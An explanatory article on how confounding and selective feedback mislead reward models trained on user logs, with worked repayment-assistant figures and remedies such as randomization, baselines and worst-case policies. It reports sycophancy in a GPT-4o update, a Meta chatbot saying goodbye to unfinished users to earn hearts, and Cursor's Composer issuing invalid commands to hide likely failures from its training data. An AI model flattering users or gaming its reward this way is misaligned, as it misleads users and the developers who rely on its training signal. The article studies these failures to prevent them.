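Suppose customers can ask the repayment assistant questions about their debts, and its replies are either long or short. Organized customers' prompts draw long replies 80% of the time, and strained customers' prompts draw them 20% of the time. Long replies lower everyone's chance of success by 5 points, perhaps because people stop reading before they reach the payment instructions. These figures are again invented:

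| | Long reply | Short reply |
|---|---|---|
| Organized customers | 4,000, of whom 65% succeed | 1,000, of whom 70% succeed |
| Strained customers | 1,000, of whom 25% succeed | 4,000, of whom 30% succeed |
| **Reward model's score** | **57** | **38** |

The company trains its reward model on the replies and outcomes alone, so the model has no information about the customer. Its best prediction of the success rate is 57% for a long reply (2,850 of 5,000 people) and 38% for a short one (1,900 of 5,000). The 19-point gap is the true effect of −5 points plus the same 24 points of confounding as in the original repayment log.

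An assistant trained on these scores sends everyone long replies. The reward model predicts that 57% of customers will succeed, 9.5 points more than the 47.5% who succeeded with the old mixture of replies. Only 45% do (the average of 65% and 25%), which is 2.5 points fewer than before. Sending everyone short replies would have achieved 50%.

Retraining on fresh outcomes does not correct the mistake. If the next 10,000 customers all get long replies and 4,500 of them succeed, the combined log shows 7,350 successes among 15,000 long replies, or 49%. The score for short replies stays at 38% because nobody receives them any more. If later customers keep succeeding at the same 45% rate, the score for long replies will never fall below 45%, so it will stay above the score for short replies.

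Most reward models also receive the prompt, which helps, but they may not receive the assistant's saved notes about the customer. Suppose those notes determine the reply's length, and the prompt indicates the customer's type correctly only 80% of the time, like the direct-debit record in the earlier example. The reward model would still score long replies 12.6 points above short ones.

### Two replies to the same person

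Developers have traditionally trained reward models on comparisons. A person sees two responses, a and b, to one prompt and picks the better one. The usual model of that choice, named after Bradley and Terry, is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, so equal scores give 50%. Now suppose that some people are more generous than others, and that person i adds uᵢ to the score of everything they read. The difference becomes

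(r(x, a) + uᵢ) − (r(x, b) + uᵢ) = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

The personal term cancels, and nobody has to measure it.

The user's effect on the outcome cancels only if both responses went to the same person. A developer could build artificial pairs from the repayment log by drawing one long reply and one short reply at random and keeping the pairs in which exactly one customer succeeded. The long reply would win 68% of these pairs because it usually went to an organized customer. If each pair instead came from two customers of the same type, with both types drawn equally often, the long reply would win only 44%.

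Deployment logs contain few true pairs because a chatbot normally gives only one reply to each message. Some services occasionally ask users to choose between two replies, but this records their opinion of the replies, not what happened afterwards. For example, a customer can say which of two repayment plans looks better, but can follow only one of them over the next six months, so the log can't include the other plan's outcome.

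Advertising avoids this problem because many people see each ad. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Meta trained a language model to suggest ad texts that people would click on. Advertisers had often tested several texts for one ad while keeping the image, title and targeting the same. Meta paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate as better, so neither text benefited from a more attractive picture or a more eager audience. A reward model trained on single ads and their click rates was worse at ranking similar texts than one trained on the pairs.

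In a ten-week trial with 34,849 randomly assigned advertisers, the resulting model raised click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, relative to a model trained only to imitate good examples. The trial is good evidence that a reward built from logged outcomes can work, but weaker evidence that pairing helps, because no advertisers got a model trained on the single-ad reward. Pairing may also not have fully cancelled audience differences, since two texts with the same targeting can still reach different people within the target audience.

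Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of human comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if the person had preferred it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at ranking new pairs than one trained on pairs. The result suggests that single responses are a workable format. It provides little evidence about confounding in logs, because the responses were selected at random, whereas in deployment the user's prompt and history influence which response appears.

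### When users want different things

For a person's influence to cancel, it must also be the same for both responses. If person i has a taste vᵢ(y) that varies with the response y, the difference vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b) stays in the comparison.

Suppose that 90% of organized customers prefer the longer of two replies and 90% of strained customers prefer the shorter. If organized customers supply 80% of the comparisons, the long reply wins 74% of them (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A reward model that can't distinguish the two groups will score long replies higher for everybody, and most strained customers will get the reply they like less. With equal numbers of comparisons from each group, the long reply would win 50%, and the reward model would score both lengths equally.

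A reward model that takes prompts as input could learn to favour long replies only for the kind of message organized customers write. This works when the message reliably indicates what kind of customer wrote it, but causes a new problem when it doesn't.

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's causal model, the user's objective affects both what the user asks and which of two responses the user chooses. The objective is therefore a confounder, even though the same person reads both responses.

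A user's expertise shapes both the questions they ask and the answers they want. For example, experts might ask technical questions and like terse answers, while beginners ask basic questions and like full explanations. A reward model trained on their choices can predict almost all of them by learning to favor terse answers to technical questions and full answers to basic ones. A beginner who then asks a technical question will get an answer written for an expert. The log contains few such cases, so training on it teaches the reward model little about what these beginners want.

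Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how strongly the type of prompt correlated with the user's objective. When the correlation is weak, the training data include every combination of prompt type and objective, and a reward model can learn what each contributes. When it is perfect, each objective occurs only with its own type of prompt, so overlap fails. They tested the reward model on mismatched cases, in which a user with one objective wrote the type of prompt associated with the other. After training on perfectly correlated data, the model's accuracy on these cases fell below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. A test set drawn from the same data would not have exposed the failure, because it would have contained no mismatched cases.

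Two changes to the reward model improved its accuracy. The multi-head model processes the prompt and response in one shared network but has a separate output for each objective, so it can score the same answer high for one user and low for another. The shared network may still use the prompt type as a proxy for the objective, so the adversarial model adds a component to predict the user's objective from the shared network's internal representation. Training changes the representation until the component can no longer predict the objective.

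The researchers gave both models each user's objective, which deployed systems seldom have. In the repayment example, this would mean knowing who is organized. The preference labels were also synthetic, because the test requires knowing what a user would have chosen in combinations missing from the log. Real people's preferences are less tidy. The study shows that a reward model can fail in this way and that the failure gets worse as prompts and objectives become more closely linked. Synthetic labels can't show how closely they are linked in real chatbot traffic.

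### Who leaves a rating

In the earlier examples, every customer had a recorded outcome, but chatbot makers often have to rely on ratings from the few users who leave them. Developers using Google's coding assistant left thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns. Nam and colleagues also looked for sentiment in the developers' next messages, and found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Part of this imbalance doesn't reflect quality, since a developer whose problem is solved can leave, while one who got a broken answer has to write again. Personality and stress also affect the tone of a message, as Nam and colleagues note. A reward model trained on tone would therefore partly learn to predict the developer's personality and stress instead of the quality of the response.

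Even a large tendency for dissatisfied people to rate more often need not change the ranking of replies. Among the ratings,

odds of a thumbs-up = odds that a user is satisfied × (share of satisfied users who rate / share of dissatisfied users who rate)

If the fraction in brackets is the same for every reply, it lowers all the odds by the same proportion and doesn't change their ranking. The ranking goes wrong when the fraction differs between kinds of user and those users get different replies.

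Suppose 60% of customers are satisfied whatever their type and whatever the length of the reply. Organized customers rate 1% of the time in either mood. Strained customers rate 1% of the time when satisfied and 4% of the time when not. With the same numbers of replies as before, the ratings look like this:

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 30 | 32 | 48% |
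| Short replies | 30 | 68 | 31% |

A reward model trained on these ratings would favour long replies by 17 points, although length makes no difference to anyone's satisfaction.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated user ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. By those scores, 62.5% of the responses were good. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied users to rate, only 26% of the ratings were positive. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate, the average rating was within 3 points of the true value.

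Ratings alone can't correct this bias. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Those ratings could come from 500 satisfied users who rated 4% of the time and 500 dissatisfied users who rated 6% of the time, or from 800 satisfied users who rated 2.5% of the time and 200 dissatisfied users who rated 15% of the time. Morandi and Viswanathan's best method came within 4 to 13 points of the true figure, but only because they gave it a rough idea of how often satisfied users rate and how much more often dissatisfied users do. A feedback dashboard shows how many ratings were negative but not how many unhappy users stayed silent, so operators can't read both facts off it, although Morandi and Viswanathan say they can.

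Unhappy users may not always be overrepresented in feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that users of the chatbot's larger version liked 4.0% of its turns and disliked about 3.0%. If users were satisfied with 80% of turns, they were three times as likely to rate a bad turn as a good one. If they were satisfied with only half, they were slightly more likely to rate the good ones. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) found that ratings of customer-service chats skewed positive, partly because many customers gave no rating.

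People who stop using a product leave no ratings. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example where 60% of users are satisfied and the others are 30 points less likely to come back. A survey of active users would then find that 68% are satisfied. For instance, if out of 100 users all 60 satisfied ones return along with 28 of the 40 dissatisfied ones, 60 of the remaining 88 are satisfied. A company that trains on the remaining users' ratings will adapt its assistant to people who already liked it.

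### Evidence from systems in use

Few companies have published the results of training a chatbot on user feedback. The published accounts describe plausible signs of confounding, but none measures how much of a reward model's score comes from the user and how much from the response.

The most detailed account is from Meta, where Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply from the company's chatbot. The training set had a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share to 10% in the training set to give the model enough positive cases.

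Hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing, and users often gave one as they were leaving. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. A contented user who is about to leave could easily prompt the goodbye and also give the heart, in which case saying goodbye to someone else would do little to earn one. Meta then trained chatbots with different weights on the heart reward. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight and 2.8% with a high one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the high-weight version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished.

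The reward model also scored justified refusals too low, because users rarely put hearts on them. Confounding may have contributed, since people who make requests that a chatbot should refuse may give fewer hearts to any reply. Removing some of these examples from the training data made little difference, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

However, the heart reward did increase hearts in a randomized test with at least a million prompts per version. The moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% (95% interval roughly 1% to 19%) and the high weight by 28% (19% to 37%). The reward model's average scores had risen by 18% and 33%. Those predictions are a little high but within the margin of error, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can write many. In the repayment example, a predicted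 gain turned out to be a loss, but here both predicted gains occurred. Whatever the reward model had learned about users, it had also learned something that makes people give hearts, which Han and colleagues think is mainly a more cheerful tone.

More hearts are not necessarily good for users. Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-point increase in the share of replies with a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying. But this compares different people, and those who like a chatbot immediately would probably both give more hearts and stay longer. The average helpfulness score from another reward model fell by 4% with the moderate weight and 16% with the high one.

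*Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with distorted beliefs, or in which users handed it value-laden decisions, for example by having it write every message to a romantic partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got thumbs-up at a higher rate than usual. Users may like these replies, which would make ratings risky to use as a reward. Or people who have such conversations may give generous ratings whatever Claude writes, as with the term uᵢ above. A pooled comparison can't separate the two explanations. The study also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on human choices, on invented prompts, and it sometimes scored the potentially more harmful response higher. Because both responses answered the same prompt, this result supports the idea that the responses themselves have some appeal.

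The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

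The episode is good evidence that a reward based on user feedback can contribute to harmful behaviour in a major product, but how much it contributed is unknown. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version that lacked only the ratings reward.

The account also does not establish confounding. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in A/B tests, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. If OpenAI assigned the versions at random, users approved because of the model itself and not because it had gone to people who are easily pleased. The simplest explanation is that many people like agreeable answers in the moment,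 so the ratings measured a real preference that was a poor guide to what is good for them.

Confounding could still have made the reward worse. People who share a personal plan and hope for encouragement may get warmer replies and also give more thumbs-up, whatever the reply says. To find out, OpenAI would need to randomly assign agreeable and less agreeable replies to people with similar prompts, then check whether the ratings differ as much as they do in its ordinary logs.

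## Building a reward that confounding cannot easily mislead

Choosing replies at random is the most reliable way to keep a reward model from learning about the user instead of the reply. Other methods need less new data or none, but they depend on assumptions that are harder to check.

### Randomizing replies within a context

The company can have its assistant draft a long and a short reply to each message and send one of them at random. Organized and strained customers then get long replies equally often, so 45% of people with long replies succeed and 50% of people with short ones. Even a reward model given only the reply will then score short replies 5 percentage points higher, which is the true effect. Training still minimizes the same loss, but because the reply is chosen at random, E[Y | x, y] equals E[Y(y) | x].

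In this example the experiment doesn't harm customers, since half of them were already getting long replies. But detecting a 5-point effect takes 1,600 people per arm, and detecting a 1-point effect takes about 39,000. Randomization is also unacceptable where one of the drafts might be dangerous.

A language model already samples its replies at random, and a developer can train on that variation directly, without a reward model. The method, called a policy gradient, estimates how the average outcome would change if the model became slightly more likely to write a given reply:

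gradient = E[Y × ∇ log π(y | x)]

As before, π(y | x) is the reply's probability, and ∇ log π is the adjustment to the model that makes y more likely. In the confounded log from the previous section, the assistant writes long replies to 80% of organized customers and 20% of strained ones. The slope with respect to its inclination to write long replies is 0.8 × 0.2 × 65 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 70 = −0.8 for organized customers. For strained customers it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 30, which is also −0.8. Both slopes are negative, correctly indicating that shorter replies are better, because each compares customers of the same type.

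This works only if the training code has the full context, including the saved notes that determine reply length. Without those notes, the code treats every reply as having had a 50% chance of being long. The slope becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × (57 − 38) = +4.75, and the assistant learns to write long replies after all.

The code editor company Cursor uses a policy gradient to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a simplified version of the reward, which gives 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, which is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25%.

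The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. Programmers also accept suggestions within seconds, and acceptance doesn't show whether the code was any good.

### Joining a small experiment to a large log

Many companies have millions of logged conversations but can randomize only a few hundred. To compare language models when users choose which one to use, Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large but confounded log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and replay. Replay means running each model again on stored contexts to see what it would have written.

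The method first uses the experiment to learn how good an output m is in context x:

r*(x, m) = E[Y | x, m, experiment]

Replay then provides the outputs that model a would write in that context, and the method averages their scores:

value of model a in context x = average of r*(x, M) over replayed outputs M

For instance, long replies might succeed 45% of the time in the experiment and short ones 50%. If one model writes long replies to 30% of messages in replay and another to 70%, their values are 48.5% and 46.5%. Neither step uses the log. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and replay are enough to determine each model's value, even if the log is confounded. The log only makes the estimates more precise.

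The proof holds only if replay reproduces what the deployed model would write and the experiment includes the models and kinds of output being compared. The outcome must also mean the same thing in every source, and the experiment's contexts must resemble those the company cares about.

The most restrictive assumption is built into their diagram and limits the method to single rounds with no memory. The repayment assistant violates it if the stored context omits the assistant's notes. Both models in an experiment might read those notes and write long replies mainly to organized customers. Randomizing which model replies would then not randomize the length of the reply, and a reward model trained on prompts and replies would still score long replies higher.

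The paper tests six ways of using the log. One benchmark has 48 news articles, 20 summarizing systems and an AI judge's scores. Each method recommends a system for new articles, and its regret is how far that system's score falls below the best system's. The last column shows the difference between each method's regret and the lowest regret in the same setting, averaged over 48 settings.

| Method | What the log contributes | What the experiment contributes | Extra regret |
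|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | Nothing | The whole reward model | 8.8% |
| OBS-Only | The whole reward model | Nothing | 7.9% |
| Representation-EXP | A compact summary of each output | A reward model that uses the summary | 77.6% |
| Grounded | A first prediction | A correction to the prediction | 7.9% |
| CVCI | Outcomes to pool with the experiment's | Outcomes, and a check on how much weight the log deserves | 4.8% |
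| CVCI-Residual | A first prediction and some data for correcting it | More data for the correction, and the same check | 24.0% |

CVCI did best overall, but no method was best in every setting. With 2,000 logged ratings and 20 randomized ones, the experiment alone had a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the log alone. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121.

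How the methods ranked also depended on how the reward was defined. In a second benchmark, on coding, Representation-EXP had the lowest regret when the reward depended on a patch's size and focus. When the reward gave full weight to whether the patch fixed the bug, Representation-EXP's regret was 0.0415 higher than the lower of OBS-Only's and CVCI's.

These results provide little evidence about severe confounding. The log alone came second in average rank on the summaries, so the simulated confounding can't have harmed the recommendations much. The researchers also built both the logs and the experiments by resampling stored outputs, and they advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomized test.

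### Subtracting a baseline

If the company can't randomize, it might predict each customer's chance of success from what it knew before the reply, then reward the reply only for the difference between the actual outcome and that prediction. This removes the customer's contribution only if reply length is unrelated to customer type among customers with the same predicted chance.

Suppose the company predicts success from the prompt, which indicates a customer's type correctly 80% of the time, while the assistant's notes still determine reply length:

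| Prompt looks | Baseline | Success with long reply | Success with short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organized | 58.6% | 62.6% (+4.0) | 50.0% (−8.6) |
| Strained | 36.4% | 45.0% (+8.6) | 32.4% (−4.0) |

Long replies score an average of 5.5 points above the baseline, and short replies score 5.5 below it. This gap has narrowed from 19 points to 11, but long replies, which are worse, still score higher.

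Two formulas in da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, explain what remains. Write s for the prompt group, a for the reply length, u for the hidden customer type and R for the reward. The logged average and the average if the company itself set the length are

E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

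Organized customers wrote 80% of the organized-looking prompts, but they received 94% of the long replies to those prompts and 50% of the short ones. The logged averages weight organized customers by these unequal shares. Weighting them at 80% for both reply lengths gives a success rate of 57% with long replies and 62% with short ones, which restores the true difference.

Using each customer's real type to set the baseline would get the direction right, with short replies ahead by 3.2 points. It would still understate the 5-point effect because the baseline for organized customers already reflects the long replies most of them received.

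Da Costa Cunha and colleagues also present an algorithm that infers the hidden factor from an agent's earlier steps. It outperformed a standard algorithm and matched one that had access to the factor, but this was in a simulated environment built to test for confounding. A chatbot developer could similarly try to infer a customer's type from earlier messages, but those messages may not reveal it.

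Baselines take little compute and remain useful alongside randomization. In a policy gradient with the full context, subtracting a baseline from the reward makes updates less noisy without changing their average.

### Correcting for who gives feedback

When the reward comes from ratings, the company can also correct for some users rating more than others. Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic, find the share of positive ratings in each, and weight each topic by its share of all conversations:

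estimated quality = Σ (topic's share of conversations × share of its ratings that are positive)

Suppose 80% of conversations are about budgeting, where 80% of users are satisfied and 1% leave a rating. The other 20% are about fees, where 30% are satisfied and 10% leave a rating. Fees produce most of the ratings, so only 44% of ratings are positive. Weighting each topic's satisfaction rate by its share of conversations gives 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70%, the true share of satisfied users.

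The calculation assumes that, within a topic, the decision to rate does not depend on quality. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the positive share would fall to 57% for budgeting and 12.5% for fees, and the weighted estimate would be 48%.

In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, reweighting by topic alone estimated 36% when the true figure was 62%, and its 95% interval excluded the true figure in all 50 repetitions. Their best method, which also uses rough knowledge of rating habits, estimated 55%. Its intervals always contained the true figure but were typically about 40 percentage points wide. The clustering step left about half of the conversations without a topic, and the analysis dropped them.

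Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing the estimate with a small set of conversations that people have graded for quality, since any difference measures the remaining bias. This requires some labelling but is much safer than relying on the topics.

A developer could also apply the weights to individual ratings when training a reward model, but the weights would not correct for who receives each kind of reply. In the repayment example, every customer's outcome is on record, so the weights would have no missing feedback to correct and the 19-point gap would remain.

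### Choosing for the worst case

A company that can't remove hidden confounding can choose the policy that would do best if the confounding were as bad as it could plausibly be. Hess and colleagues use a sensitivity parameter, Γ, to limit how far a hidden factor can change the odds of receiving a particular reply. Their method calculates the worst average outcome each candidate policy could have within that limit, then picks the policy whose worst average outcome is best.

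In the reward example, 57% of customers with long replies succeeded. With Γ = 2, the other half of customers might have succeeded only half as often with long replies, or 28.5%. Sending everyone long replies could therefore lower overall success to (57 + 28.5) / 2, or about 43%. The existing assistant achieves 47.5%, so a cautious company would keep it and avoid the 2.5-point loss that long replies would actually cause.

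The same caution also prevents a gain. Giving everyone short replies would raise success to 50%, but the worst case for short replies is (38 + 19) / 2 = 28.5%, so the company would never choose them. Setting Γ below 1.5 removes the protection, because the worst case for long replies is then above 47.5% and the company would switch to them.

Hess and colleagues measured how much each method improved on a random policy in simulated data. With weak confounding (Γ = 2), a standard doubly robust method improved the average outcome by 1.30 and theirs by 1.12. With stronger confounding (Γ = 6), the standard method improved it by 0.18, theirs by 0.89, and Kallus and Zhou's earlier worst-case method by 0.40. The Kallus and Zhou method optimizes the guaranteed gain over a baseline policy, and it quickly reverts to that baseline as Γ increases.

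Both worst-case methods used the correct Γ in that comparison, but a real company would not know it. When the researchers added confounding to data from a stroke trial, their method did best at a Γ of 24. Without the original trial to check against, an analyst would have had little reason to choose that value. The method also works only with a fixed list of options, such as four treatments, so a developer would have to group free-text replies into a few types before using it.

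### Three tests before using a reward

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the reward should pass three tests before it trains anything.

**Does the score track the kind of user when quality is the same?** The test should compare replies within one context. A good reward may give higher scores in organized customers' conversations because those customers do succeed more often, so higher scores there are not evidence of a problem. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, they similarly report that average scores for different prompts often reflected style and conversation length instead of difficulty.

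The developer can use the reward model to score a reply written for an organized customer and an equally good one written for a strained customer, treating both as answers to the same message. For example, mentioning a savings goal might have no effect on repayment but appear in 70% of replies to organized customers and 30% of replies to strained ones. A reward model that has learned to give higher scores for the mention will score the organized customer's reply higher in 49% of pairs and the strained customer's higher in 9%, with ties in the rest. An unbiased model would not favor either group's replies. Developers should include users whose goals don't match their style of prompt, because the models Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested failed in those cases. The adversarial model they tried is one possible fix.

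A developer can use a randomized slice of traffic to test whether the reward model ranks replies correctly. For each message in the slice, the developer drafts two replies, records which one the model scores higher, and sends one at random. If the model ranks replies correctly, customers who get the higher-scored reply should do better than those who get the other. In the repayment example, the confounded model always scores the long reply higher, but customers who get the long reply succeed less often, so the model fails the test. The slice must be separate from any randomized data used in training.

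A live trial can test whether the trained assistant delivers the predicted gain. In the repayment example, it would show that sending everyone long replies lowers success.

The twelfth version of Meta's character model was similarly disappointing. On prompts from users, the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old one's 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than successful versions usually reached. In a randomized week-long test, the share of days on which people used the characters was almost unchanged (+0.05%), and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the reward model rather than confounding, though a live trial reveals either problem. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Seven of the eight versions released after launch did increase engagement.

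The measure of how much people use the characters averages only over those who used them at all, so a version that drove away casual users could raise the average without anyone using the characters more. The trial should count everyone it assigned and measure something other than the reward.

A rule for discarding data can bias both the reward and the trial. Cursor trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' reactions, and at first it discarded cases in which the agent issued an invalid command. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In a later A/B test, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

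### Renewing the randomized data

Randomized data shows how well a reward model ranks the replies in that data, but training then produces other kinds of replies. If short replies do better because customers read as far as the payment instructions, the assistant will learn to write shorter replies and may eventually leave out the instructions. A slice that compared 300-word and 100-word replies has no information about 20-word replies, so the reward model could pass the second test on old data and still give 20-word replies its highest score.

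The policy gradient has the same limit, because its formula averages over replies sampled from the current model. After an update, the stored replies come from the previous model. Cursor therefore releases a new version of Tab and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. For Composer the cycle takes about five hours, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

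Meta's results show that preference data can become outdated quickly. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with 60.8% of annotators' choices in that month's live chats but only 50.3% in October's, about the same as guessing. In a separate A/B test, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one on prompts from recent conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The first copy increased use by 10.6% relative to the second. Neither result isolates the effect of the changing model, because users and characters were changing too.

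The repayment company can't collect new six-month outcomes every few hours, but it could keep randomizing replies for a small share of customers under every version of the assistant. Until those customers' outcomes arrive, a high penalty β would keep each new version close to one whose results the company already knows.
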